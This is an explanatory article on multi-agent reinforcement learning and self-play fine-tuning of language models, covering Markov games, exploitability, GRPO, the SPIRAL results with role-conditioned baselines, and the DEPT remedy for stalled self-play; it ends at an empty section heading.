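# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and self-play fine-tuning of language models

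## What is multi-agent training, and where did it fail before language models?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The methods were developed on board games, card games and video games, with fairly small neural networks that usually started from random play. Since 2023 researchers have applied them to large language models, which produce text and have already learned from an enormous body of human writing. The models play poker, negotiate prices, bluff in the party game Werewolf and work in teams, often against or beside copies of themselves. Training a model with its current or an earlier version as the opponent or partner is called self-play.

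The older work produced famous successes, including superhuman chess and Go, but also a few recurring failures. We need some game theory and one training recipe to ask precisely whether those failures also occur when the learner is a language model.

### Games, policies and equilibria

The standard model for multi-agent training is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each player. Game theorists call it a stochastic game. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), "stochastic" emphasizes that the transitions are random, and "Markov" that they are memoryless, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. For a language model, the state is roughly the text of the game so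 far and an action is the next message. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible messages as "combinatorial and open-ended", which makes it impractical to check every possible reply.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. Formally, it maps what the agent observes to a probability for each available action. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights and prompt. Agents often observe only part of the state, as in poker. Games like this have imperfect information. Games with simultaneous moves also have imperfect information, because each agent chooses before seeing the others' moves.

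Games fall into three classes according to their reward functions. In a zero-sum game one side's gain equals the other side's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. In a fully cooperative game all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly align, as when two negotiators both want a deal but each wants the larger share. Hao and colleagues write a mixed-motive payoff as a weighted sum, $u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)v^{\text{col}}$, where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is player $i$'s private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ is a payoff the whole group shares, and $\alpha_i$ sets how selfish the player is. Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player case.

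A player's best response is the policy that earns the most when the other players' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome can still be bad. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, even though both would earn more by cooperating.

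Equilibria often require randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any lean towards one move. Equilibria in games with hidden information generally require randomness too. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this keeps the training signal noisy even near equilibrium. An agent learning alone randomises mostly to explore, and does so less as it improves, but in self-play the randomness is part of the solution and has to stay.

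### What is special about two-player zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games have a property that makes life much easier. Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the expected payoff to player 1 when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Then

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v^*.$$

The left side is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. The middle is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. Both equal $v^*$, the value of the game, which is player 1's payoff in every equilibrium.

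It follows that equilibria are interchangeable. If two separate training runs each end in an equilibrium, player 1 from the first run can be paired with player 2 from the second. Player 1's policy secures at least $v^*$ against any opponent, and player 2's policy concedes at most $v^*$. The pair therefore produces exactly $v^*$, and neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the pair is also an equilibrium. This means practitioners can safely mix opponents from different runs.

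Outside this class the argument fails, because no single number serves as $v^*$. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they crash if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right. Equilibria can also differ in quality. In the stag hunt, two players may settle on a joint venture with a high payoff or on a safe alternative with a lower one. Adding a third player is enough to break the guarantee even when payoffs still sum to zero, because two players can then gain or lose together while the third player's payoff offsets the total.

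### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game there is therefore a sensible way to grade a policy without choosing an opponent to test it on: ask how badly the worst opponent could hurt it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

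The first term is what a best-responding player 1 earns against $\pi_2$. The second is what $\pi_1$ earns when player 2 best-responds. Half the difference is the average winnings of a perfect opponent who plays each seat half the time. It is zero exactly when $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ form a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win worth 1 point and a loss worth −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.25. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 on average, so always playing paper is the best response. If both players use the original policy, the formula gives $(0.25-(-0.25))/2=0.25$. A player who always chooses rock has exploitability 1, the maximum, and a player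 who chooses each move with equal probability has exploitability 0.

The best response to an opponent who plays rock slightly more often than paper or scissors is to play paper every time, which is itself as exploitable as a policy can be.

Some papers, including *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), report NashConv, which adds the two players' shortfalls without halving the sum. Its values are therefore twice as large, which is easy to miss when comparing numbers across papers. For games with more players, Fan and Farina average what each player could gain by deviating alone. This average matches the formula above in two-player zero-sum games. With more players it still measures distance from equilibrium, but a value of zero no longer means that a policy is safe against whatever the others might do together.

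Exploitability is also a blunt measure. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one fatal line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Computing exploitability exactly requires traversing the whole game, which is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, with about $10^{160}$. When a game is too large, researchers train an opponent against the frozen policy and use its winnings as a lower bound on exploitability.

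### How reward changes a model

Most of the training in this field uses some form of policy gradient, which is simpler than the name suggests. The current model plays a batch of games. A rule scores each one, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The trainer subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect anyway, and what remains is the advantage. Then the trainer adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compresses all of this into one line:

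$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the gradient is the direction to move them to make action $a$ more probable in state $s$, and the advantage $A$ sets the sign and size of the step.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of the noise in the updates, and it leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the chosen action. Suppose a game gives a reward of 11 for a win and 10 for a loss. Without a baseline, every update strongly raises the probability of the sampled move, even if the move loses, and the useful signal is the small difference between two large increases. With a baseline of 10.5, winning moves become more likely and losing moves less likely.

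The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns its baseline with a second network that predicts the score. For a language model that means holding another very large model in memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper), and the group supplies its own baseline:

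$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a model plays four games from the same start and wins one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the win gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each loss about −0.58. If all four games end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the result. In basic GRPO, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so a useful bluff and an irrelevant remark get equal credit. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy of the model. A common variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all outputs score alike.

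This recipe describes a single agent. The simplest way to use it in a game with several agents is to let each one maximise its own reward and treat the other learners as part of a fixed environment, which researchers call independent reinforcement learning. But the environment changes as the other agents learn.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Self-play repeatedly finds a policy that beats the current one and replaces the current one with it. This works well in chess because a player who beats a strong player will usually beat a weak one. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive when each agent has a rating and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings, $\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$. They proved that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in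 which each agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others.

Rock-paper-scissors has only the cyclic part. If self-play starts with an agent that always plays rock, training produces an agent that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, so the win rates look like steady progress, but the fourth agent is identical to the first. Balduzzi and colleagues also found this problem in less trivial games. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited forces among several battlefields, methods that trained against a population of earlier agents greatly outperformed plain self-play.

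Policy-gradient methods can represent the random policies that equilibrium requires, but they are not guaranteed to find them. In rock-paper-scissors, a lean towards rock makes paper the better response, and as paper becomes more common, scissors becomes the better response. The policy can keep circling the even mixture without ever reaching it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games with no hidden information, but can oscillate in games that have hidden information or are not zero-sum.

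For years the accepted fix was to borrow algorithms from game theory. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) grows a population of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to an equilibrium mixture of its members. Counterfactual regret minimization adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. All three have convergence guarantees in their exact form. But fictitious play and PSRO require solving an entire reinforcement learning problem at every step, and neural versions of counterfactual regret minimization have suffered from noisy estimates or poor coverage of the game.

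Rudolph and colleagues put this accepted view to the test in 2025 and it did not hold up. They wrote fast code for exact exploitability in five games, among them a version of Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, each with millions of distinct decision situations. Then they ran seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. The specialised methods failed to beat ordinary, well-tuned policy gradients, and PSRO was mostly not competitive. What made the difference, on their account, is regularisation, which they illustrate with an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent:

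$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term increases expected reward, where $q(A)$ is the value of an action. KL measures how far apart two policies are. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" policy $\rho$, typically the uniform one, and the third keeps each step small. PPO has close equivalents of all three, but earlier researchers had probably set the pull towards randomness too low, since single-agent problems need less of it. This kind of regularisation also has theoretical support. Fan and Farina cite proofs that policy gradients using it reach an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in time polynomial in the number of states.

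The experiment has acknowledged limits: it covered five games, four of them similar, tested one algorithm from each specialised family apart from the policy gradients, and capped each run at 10 million steps. Still, the results suggest that cycling comes from self-play with too little regularisation, and that training a population of agents, which takes a lot of compute, may not be the only remedy. In language-model training, the GRPO penalty for drifting from the reference model has the same mathematical form as the magnet term, with the starting model in place of the uniform policy. It is unclear whether this penalty also prevents cycling, since the starting model may itself be far from equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning switch the penalty off.

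### Three old problems and a doubt

Cycling is one route to a bad policy, and regularisation may close it. Three broader problems remained from the era of small networks.

The first failure is in equilibrium selection. When a game has several equilibria, training may lead an agent to a poor one or to one that doesn't match its partner's. Small networks trained by self-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with limited hints, tended to develop private signalling codes and then score badly with partners from other training runs.

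The second failure is exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained agents with a standard policy-gradient method on two small bluffing games, and found that a perfect opponent could win slightly more from them than from a player choosing at random. The agents' NashConv, a measure of exploitability, was 4.78 against the random player's 4.74 in Leduc poker, and 1.58 against 1.56 in Liar's Dice. Most of this weakness didn't show in ordinary matches, where a near-equilibrium opponent won only 0.72 and 0.66 points per game from the same agents. The agents used untuned default settings, and nobody expected them to be strong. But the team also trained its own version of AlphaZero, the self-play system known for chess and Go, and an opponent trained specifically against it learned to exploit it too.

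The third is emergent defection, in which agents learn to betray each other without being programmed to. Small networks that each maximised their own reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tended to end in mutual defection, although steady cooperation would have earned both a higher reward. The large literature on remedies includes work on binding contracts, reputation, built-in aversion to unequal outcomes, and opponent shaping, which trains an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agent learns or does.

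In 2024, nobody knew whether these lessons carried over to language models. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, listed the question among the field's open problems and gave three reasons for doubt. First, a classical game-playing agent has an explicit objective, whereas a language model does not, and most of its behaviour comes from predicting human text. Second, that text also passes on human cognitive biases, so the model isn't a straightforward maximiser. Third, language models are huge, and classical multi-agent methods scale badly with size. There was some early evidence that known remedies could make language models cooperate more, but Anwar and colleagues treated it as preliminary.

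The argument from size has held up least well. By early 2026, Hao and colleagues could already cite language models trained by self-play over many turns of a game. The argument from missing objectives is strongest for models that are only prompted. It is somewhat weaker when a trainer rewards the model for winning, because the training then has an explicit objective.

The difference in starting point is harder to dismiss. A small network learns from scratch, while a language model has already learned patterns of behavior from human writing. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this could change the learning dynamics and therefore the equilibrium that training reaches. The effect could be good or bad, because human writing contains many shared conventions that might help agents coordinate even if they haven't trained together, but also many examples of people cheating each other.

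## How does a language model learn by playing a zero-sum game against itself?

A language model generates its own training data by playing both sides of a zero-sum game. A short program can determine the result of each game, and the opponent improves whenever the model does, so nobody has to write problems or mark answers. Most researchers who train models this way care little about the games themselves and hope that learning to win one, such as three-card poker, will also make the model better at mathematics.

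### The forerunner: Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play a word game, Adversarial Taboo, against itself. An attacker sees a secret word and tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says it without noticing. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. The game is a tie if the turns run out first. A program decides the result by searching for the word in what the defender wrote.

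Two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not reliably follow these rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained them to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. In each of three rounds of self-play that followed, a frozen copy of the model played both roles, with target words drawn from a list of 50,000 common words, and training then reinforced the winners' turns. They left out the losers' turns because negative advantages could destabilise training and damage the models' general command of language.

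The average score of LLaMA-2-7B on eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. Imitating GPT-4 alone raised it to 50.2, and imitation plus ordinary instruction fine-tuning raised it to 51.2, so self-play accounts for only about 1.4 points of the gain. The same procedure with two guessing games that have no adversary, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, left the model below its original score. Cheng and colleagues credit the competition for the difference, but they also note that Guess My City covers a narrower range of topics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

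### One training loop

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) dropped the imitation stage, learned from losses as well as wins, and updated the model continuously, so that it always faced its current self. They used three small games:

- Tic-tac-toe, on the usual three-by-three board.
- Kuhn poker, which has three cards (jack, queen and king). Each player gets one and the third stays hidden. Players can check, bet, call or fold.
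- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each player values the goods differently.

The negotiation is zero-sum even though a good trade can benefit both sides, because the program that runs the game converts the outcome into a win, a loss or a draw, and one player's win is always the other's loss. A deal that helps both players equally therefore earns nothing.

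A single model plays both seats. The system samples a game and gives the model a text description of the position and a prompt that assigns it a seat. In games with hidden information, the text also includes the earlier moves. The model writes its reasoning and then an action. A program extracts the action, updates the game and passes the new position to the same model in the other seat. In one hand of Kuhn poker, for example, the model holds the jack and the opponent has bet. The model writes that folding is better because a jack can't win, so calling would lose two chips and folding loses only one.

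No turn earns anything until the game is over. The winner then gets a return of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The weights move along this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p\in\{0,1\}}\;\sum_{t\in T_p}A_{G,p}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t^{(p)}\mid s_t,p,G\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete game of type $G$, $p$ is the seat, $T_p$ is the set of turns that seat took, and $y_t^{(p)}$ is everything the model wrote on turn $t$, including its reasoning. The advantage $A_{G,p}(\tau)$ is the same for all of a seat's turns in that game, so the seat's good and bad moves get equal credit, as in basic GRPO.

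The two sums are separate because a model playing both seats of a zero-sum game always earns exactly zero in total, leaving nothing to maximise, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameSmith*. Each seat therefore needs its own objective, which makes this independent reinforcement learning, except that the two learners share their weights.

A training run makes 400 updates with 128 samples each and takes about 25 hours on eight H100 processors for a model with 4 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so the training loop has no equivalent of the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. The main remaining restraint is a limit on the size of each update.

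### Why each seat needs its own baseline

The two roles in a game are rarely equal. Moving first helps in tic-tac-toe, while the second player in Kuhn poker sees the first player's move before acting. A win from the better role is partly due to that role, so the baseline subtracted from the reward should account for the advantage.

A single baseline for both seats can't correct for one seat's advantage. Every decisive game adds a 1 and a −1 to the average, so the shared baseline stays close to zero and subtracting it changes almost nothing. Training then tends to reinforce whatever the model happened to write in the favoured seat. The resulting gradients are noisier than with a separate baseline for each seat, which can be enough to ruin a training run. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on stalled self-play, describes these gradients as biased, but strictly speaking they aren't, because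 a shared baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

The remedy of Liu and colleagues is role-conditioned advantage estimation. It keeps a running average of returns for every combination of game and seat:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p(\tau),\qquad A_{G,p}(\tau)=R_p(\tau)-b_{G,p}$$

The decay rate $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the average mostly reflects the last few dozen games. Suppose the first seat's baseline in tic-tac-toe stands at 0.3, and the first player wins. The algorithm updates the baseline before it computes the advantage:

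$$b=0.95\times0.3+0.05\times1=0.335,\qquad A=1-0.335=0.665$$

The second seat's baseline is −0.3, because both baselines start at zero and record the same games with opposite signs. For the loser:

$$b=0.95\times(-0.3)+0.05\times(-1)=-0.335,\qquad A=-1-(-0.335)=-0.665$$

Each game's result is included in the baseline that is subtracted from it. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $A=\alpha(R-b_{\text{old}})$, so the only effect of updating the baseline first is to shrink every advantage by 5%.

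If the second player wins from the same starting point, that seat's baseline moves to −0.235 and its advantage is 1.235, nearly twice what the favourite gets for winning. A draw has a raw reward of zero, but it gives the second seat an advantage of 0.285 and the first seat −0.285, so drawing from the worse seat counts as a small success.

The baseline also has to change during training, because the value of a seat depends on how well the model plays. In one run, the first player won 42.7% of self-play games at the start and 62.4% by step 400. The first player's average return rose from about −0.15 to about +0.25, so a correction fixed at the start would have had the wrong sign by the end.

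### The collapse of reasoning text

Liu and colleagues ran the same training without the role-conditioned baselines. After about 200 steps the model had stopped reasoning, though other passages in the paper put the collapse as early as step 100 or 150. Its responses shrank from roughly 2,000 characters to little more than a bare action such as "bet". Its score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12%, and on general reasoning from 44% to 40%. The size of the updates varied erratically and then dropped to nearly zero, which means the model had settled into this behaviour. With the baselines, responses stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters and general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%.

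This run had no baseline. A baseline shared by both players would have made little difference, since in a zero-sum game it would have stayed near zero.

Liu and colleagues blame noisy gradients for pushing the model towards a degenerate policy. That fits the erratic updates, though the experiment doesn't show why the noise led to short answers in particular. Part of the explanation is probably that the reward depends only on the game result, not on the reasoning. A bare "bet" can win a hand of Kuhn poker, so once the reasoning text starts to shrink, the reward does little to restore it.

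### Gains outside the games

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks unrelated to games to see whether the training helps elsewhere. Six test mathematics (MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math). GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 winning games that Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, played against itself. The average scores, in percent, were as follows.

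| Starting model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, reliably scored higher after self-play than after imitating expert games. Over three random seeds, self-play averaged 44.5 and imitation averaged 39.6, each within about half a point. Doubling the number of expert games to roughly 52,000 left the imitation score almost unchanged at 39.7.

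Models that had already been trained to answer questions well gained much less from self-play. The three "Base" models, which have had no training to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0, and on MATH500 it did better after imitation (51.8) than after self-play (49.8). Small gains were not limited to the Llama family. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model with extensive reasoning training, gained 1.4 points, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B gained 1.8.

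Self-play also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone, its benchmark average rose from 34.0 to 43.4 with self-play, but fell to 33.4 with Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite as a fixed opponent and to 29.6 with Mistral-Small-3. The model's win rate against Gemini still rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model found weaknesses to exploit and that nothing in the training pushed it to learn more. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) also reports that self-play was the most effective way to learn adversarial games, in experiments with Qwen2-7B.

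In self-play, the model won between 51% and 52% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the challenge stayed steady. It is weak evidence of progress, because a policy that cycled through the same strategies could have the same win rate. Results against an outside opponent are more convincing. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 12.5% to 67.4% over a self-play run that never included Gemini.

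*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) independently reran the official SPIRAL code with Qwen3-4B-Base and found a smaller gain. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Half of that gain came from Minerva Math. MATH500 rose from 65.8 to 71.0, while AMC23 fell from 50 to 45, a difference of two answers on a 40-question test. Both runs improved the average score, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

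### Is it strategy that transfers?

Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns patterns of thought from the games that carry over to other tasks. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and pattern recognition appeared in 35% and 45%. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

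This is suggestive at best, because it shows that the same habits appear in both places, not that one caused the other. Listing the cases, the habit that carried over best, is also the least strategic of the three. It is good practice in almost any problem and common in human writing. Weighing outcomes by their probability is closer to the reasoning needed for poker, and it carried over worst, though it isn't useful in many mathematics problems.

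The gains could have a more mundane explanation, such as a change in how much the model writes before answering. Its reasoning during games fell from about 4,060 tokens per turn at the start to about 2,030 at step 400, so it seems unlikely that it improved just by learning to write more. It may have benefited from writing less, if the base model tended to ramble.

Better formatting is a more plausible explanation. At the start of training, the average game lasted 1.69 moves, but winning at tic-tac-toe takes at least five. Many early games must have ended because the model made an illegal move or wrote something the program couldn't read. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Much of the early learning was therefore in producing legal moves that the program could read.

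This effect can be large. In Pig Dice, a game of repeated dice rolls that the models never trained on, the base model beat Gemini in 0.2% of games. After training on tic-tac-toe, poker or negotiation alone, it won about 98% in each case, and so did an instruction-tuned model with no game training. The negotiation game, which involves trading wheat for wood, can't have taught the model much about dice. Differences in skill appeared only when the three specialists played one another, where the poker specialist won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

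The fixed-opponent runs help show how much of the improvement comes from better formatting. A model that beats Gemini in most games has certainly learned to produce legal moves in the right format. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, where the model has to pick a lettered option, training against Gemini produced roughly three quarters of the gain from self-play on the same game. MMLU-Pro, for example, rose from 47.2 to 55.5, against 57.7 for self-play. But training against Gemini lowered scores on competition mathematics. AMC23 fell from 42.4 to 29.8, while self-play raised it to 61.2. Better formatting could therefore explain much of the improvement on multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain the gains in mathematics from self-play.

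Imitation is a tougher control, because expert games contain both the right format and good reasoning. It gave Qwen3-4B-Base 5.7 of the 10.5 points. Li and colleagues took this further by varying what the model imitated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on text from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, and measured the average over 13 benchmarks:

| What the model imitated | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 45.5 |
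| Game moves with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| The three SPIRAL games, with reasoning | 60.6 |
| Logic, spatial and mathematics problems, with reasoning | 60.8 |

The second row doesn't fully settle whether format matters. The training there taught the model to answer without thinking, so a drop was to be expected, and learning to set out an argument neatly might still explain the benefit. The last two rows show that training on reasoning about tic-tac-toe and poker helped as much as training on reasoning about ordinary problems, even though over 40% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. If the subject makes so little difference, the benefit must come from the way the teacher reasons. Self-play after imitating the SPIRAL games added just 1.9 points, and between 0.2 and 1.1 on three other models. Those models had less left to gain than an untrained one, so the small increases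 don't refute the original result, but they do suggest that self-play and imitation provide largely the same benefit.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average from 34.0 to 46.0, compared with 44.5 after training on games alone. Games followed by mathematics reached 46.5, and mathematics followed by games reached 47.9. Most of the two gains overlap, since doing both should bring a much larger gain if games and mathematics taught different skills.

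Feng and colleagues object that a win earns the same reward whether the model compared expected values or followed a rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which is useless outside poker. They had GPT-4 score how general the reasoning in each game was and multiplied the advantage by that score, with a bonus for reasoning that developed over the turns. The average on the eight benchmarks rose to 43.3, compared with 37.5 for their run of plain SPIRAL. This supports their objection but weakens the case for learning from games, because much of the improvement now comes from another model's assessment of the reasoning.

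Strategy seems to carry over to closely related games. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on larger versions of the training games, with a five-by-five board, five poker cards and eight resources. The self-play model won 36.1% of games on average, compared with 18.4% for a model trained to imitate a stronger player and 11.0% for the base model. In five-card poker the self-play model won 50.1%, almost as often as in the three-card game, while the imitation model's rate fell from 43.6% to 28.6%. Later projects have also reported benefits in less similar tasks. For example, *MARSHAL* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports that self-play in strategic games helped models working in teams.

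For mathematics, the evidence fits better with a model learning to use abilities it already had than with it gaining new ones. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Adversarial Taboo, contrasting its own method with "merely activating latent abilities in pre-trained models". That method trains models to defend correct solutions against misleading critics and to fix wrong ones with a helpful critic's advice. Even though it uses real mathematics problems, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 only from 49.4 to 51.7.

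*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used search to find good moves in artificial games and trained models on the results. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, which has an optional thinking mode, improved at mathematics with that mode off. With it on, the model was already close to its ceiling and had little room to improve.

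## Why does self-play stall, and what keeps it going?

In games played through conversation, self-play often stalls long before the model plays well. A move in these games can be any message, whereas tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker offer only a handful of moves per turn. *Breaking the Impasse* shows this stall for Qwen3-4B-Base on a trading game. The model's reward rose and its games grew longer, so it was learning the rules, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. Meanwhile, nearly all its games against itself began to end with the same result.

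### How the gradient vanishes

Uniform results stop the training because the baseline catches up with the reward. Let $R$ be the reward for one seat, $b$ its baseline, and $r$ the reward that almost every game now brings:

$$\Pr(R=r)\to 1\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; b\approx\mathbb{E}[R]\to r$$

$$A=R-b\;\to\;r-r=0$$

When the advantage is zero, training doesn't change the model, however badly it plays. This is true whether the usual result is a draw or a win for the first player, because each player position has its own baseline.

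The signal fades even before the results become completely uniform. *Breaking the Impasse* derives a limit on the size of the average update:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert\le G\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here $G$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The square root is 1 for a seat that wins half its games and loses the rest, but about 0.2 for a seat that wins 99 games in 100, which makes the limit about a fifth as large.

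### DEPT: rewarding the unusual result

The paper's remedy is dual-scale evolutionary policy training, or DEPT, which detects uniform results and then changes the baseline to bring the advantages back. It first measures how varied the results are. If $p_o$ is the share of games in the current batch with outcome $o$ (win, draw or loss), the match entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_o p_o\log p_o.$$

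It is 1 when the three outcomes are equally common and 0 when only one occurs.

DEPT also checks whether the average reward is still changing. It keeps two running averages for each seat. The latest game gets half the weight in the fast average and only 5% in the slow one. The two drift apart while the model's results are changing and come together when they settle. The intervention coefficient combines this comparison with the entropy:

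$$\lambda=\big(1-\tanh|b^{\text{fast}}-b^{\text{slow}}|\big)\sqrt{1-H}$$

It approaches 1 when the averages agree and the games all end alike. DEPT then mixes the slow average with a second value, $V$, which depends on how the game ended:

$$\tilde b=(1-\lambda)\,b^{\text{slow}}+\lambda V,\qquad \tilde A=R-\tilde b$$

If the game had the most common outcome, $V$ is the highest value the fast average has ever reached. Otherwise, $V$ is the lowest. Five wins in a row take the fast average from 0 to 0.97, so the highest and lowest values are soon close to 1 and −1.

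Suppose the first player wins 90% of games, with 5% draws and 5% losses, and both averages have settled. The entropy is 0.36 and $\lambda$ is 0.80, which gives these advantages:

| Seat and result | Ordinary advantage | DEPT advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins (90%) | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| First player draws (5%) | −0.85 | 0.63 |
| First player loses (5%) | −1.85 | −0.37 |
| Second player loses (90%) | −0.15 | −1.63 |
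| Second player draws (5%) | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Second player wins (5%) | 1.85 | 1.97 |

Most of the new pressure falls on the second player, who usually loses and is now penalized far more for it. But the first player now has a reason to prefer a draw to a win. DEPT's baseline, unlike an ordinary one, depends on the game's result and therefore on the model's moves, so it changes the training objective as well as the noise.

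### Results in three language games

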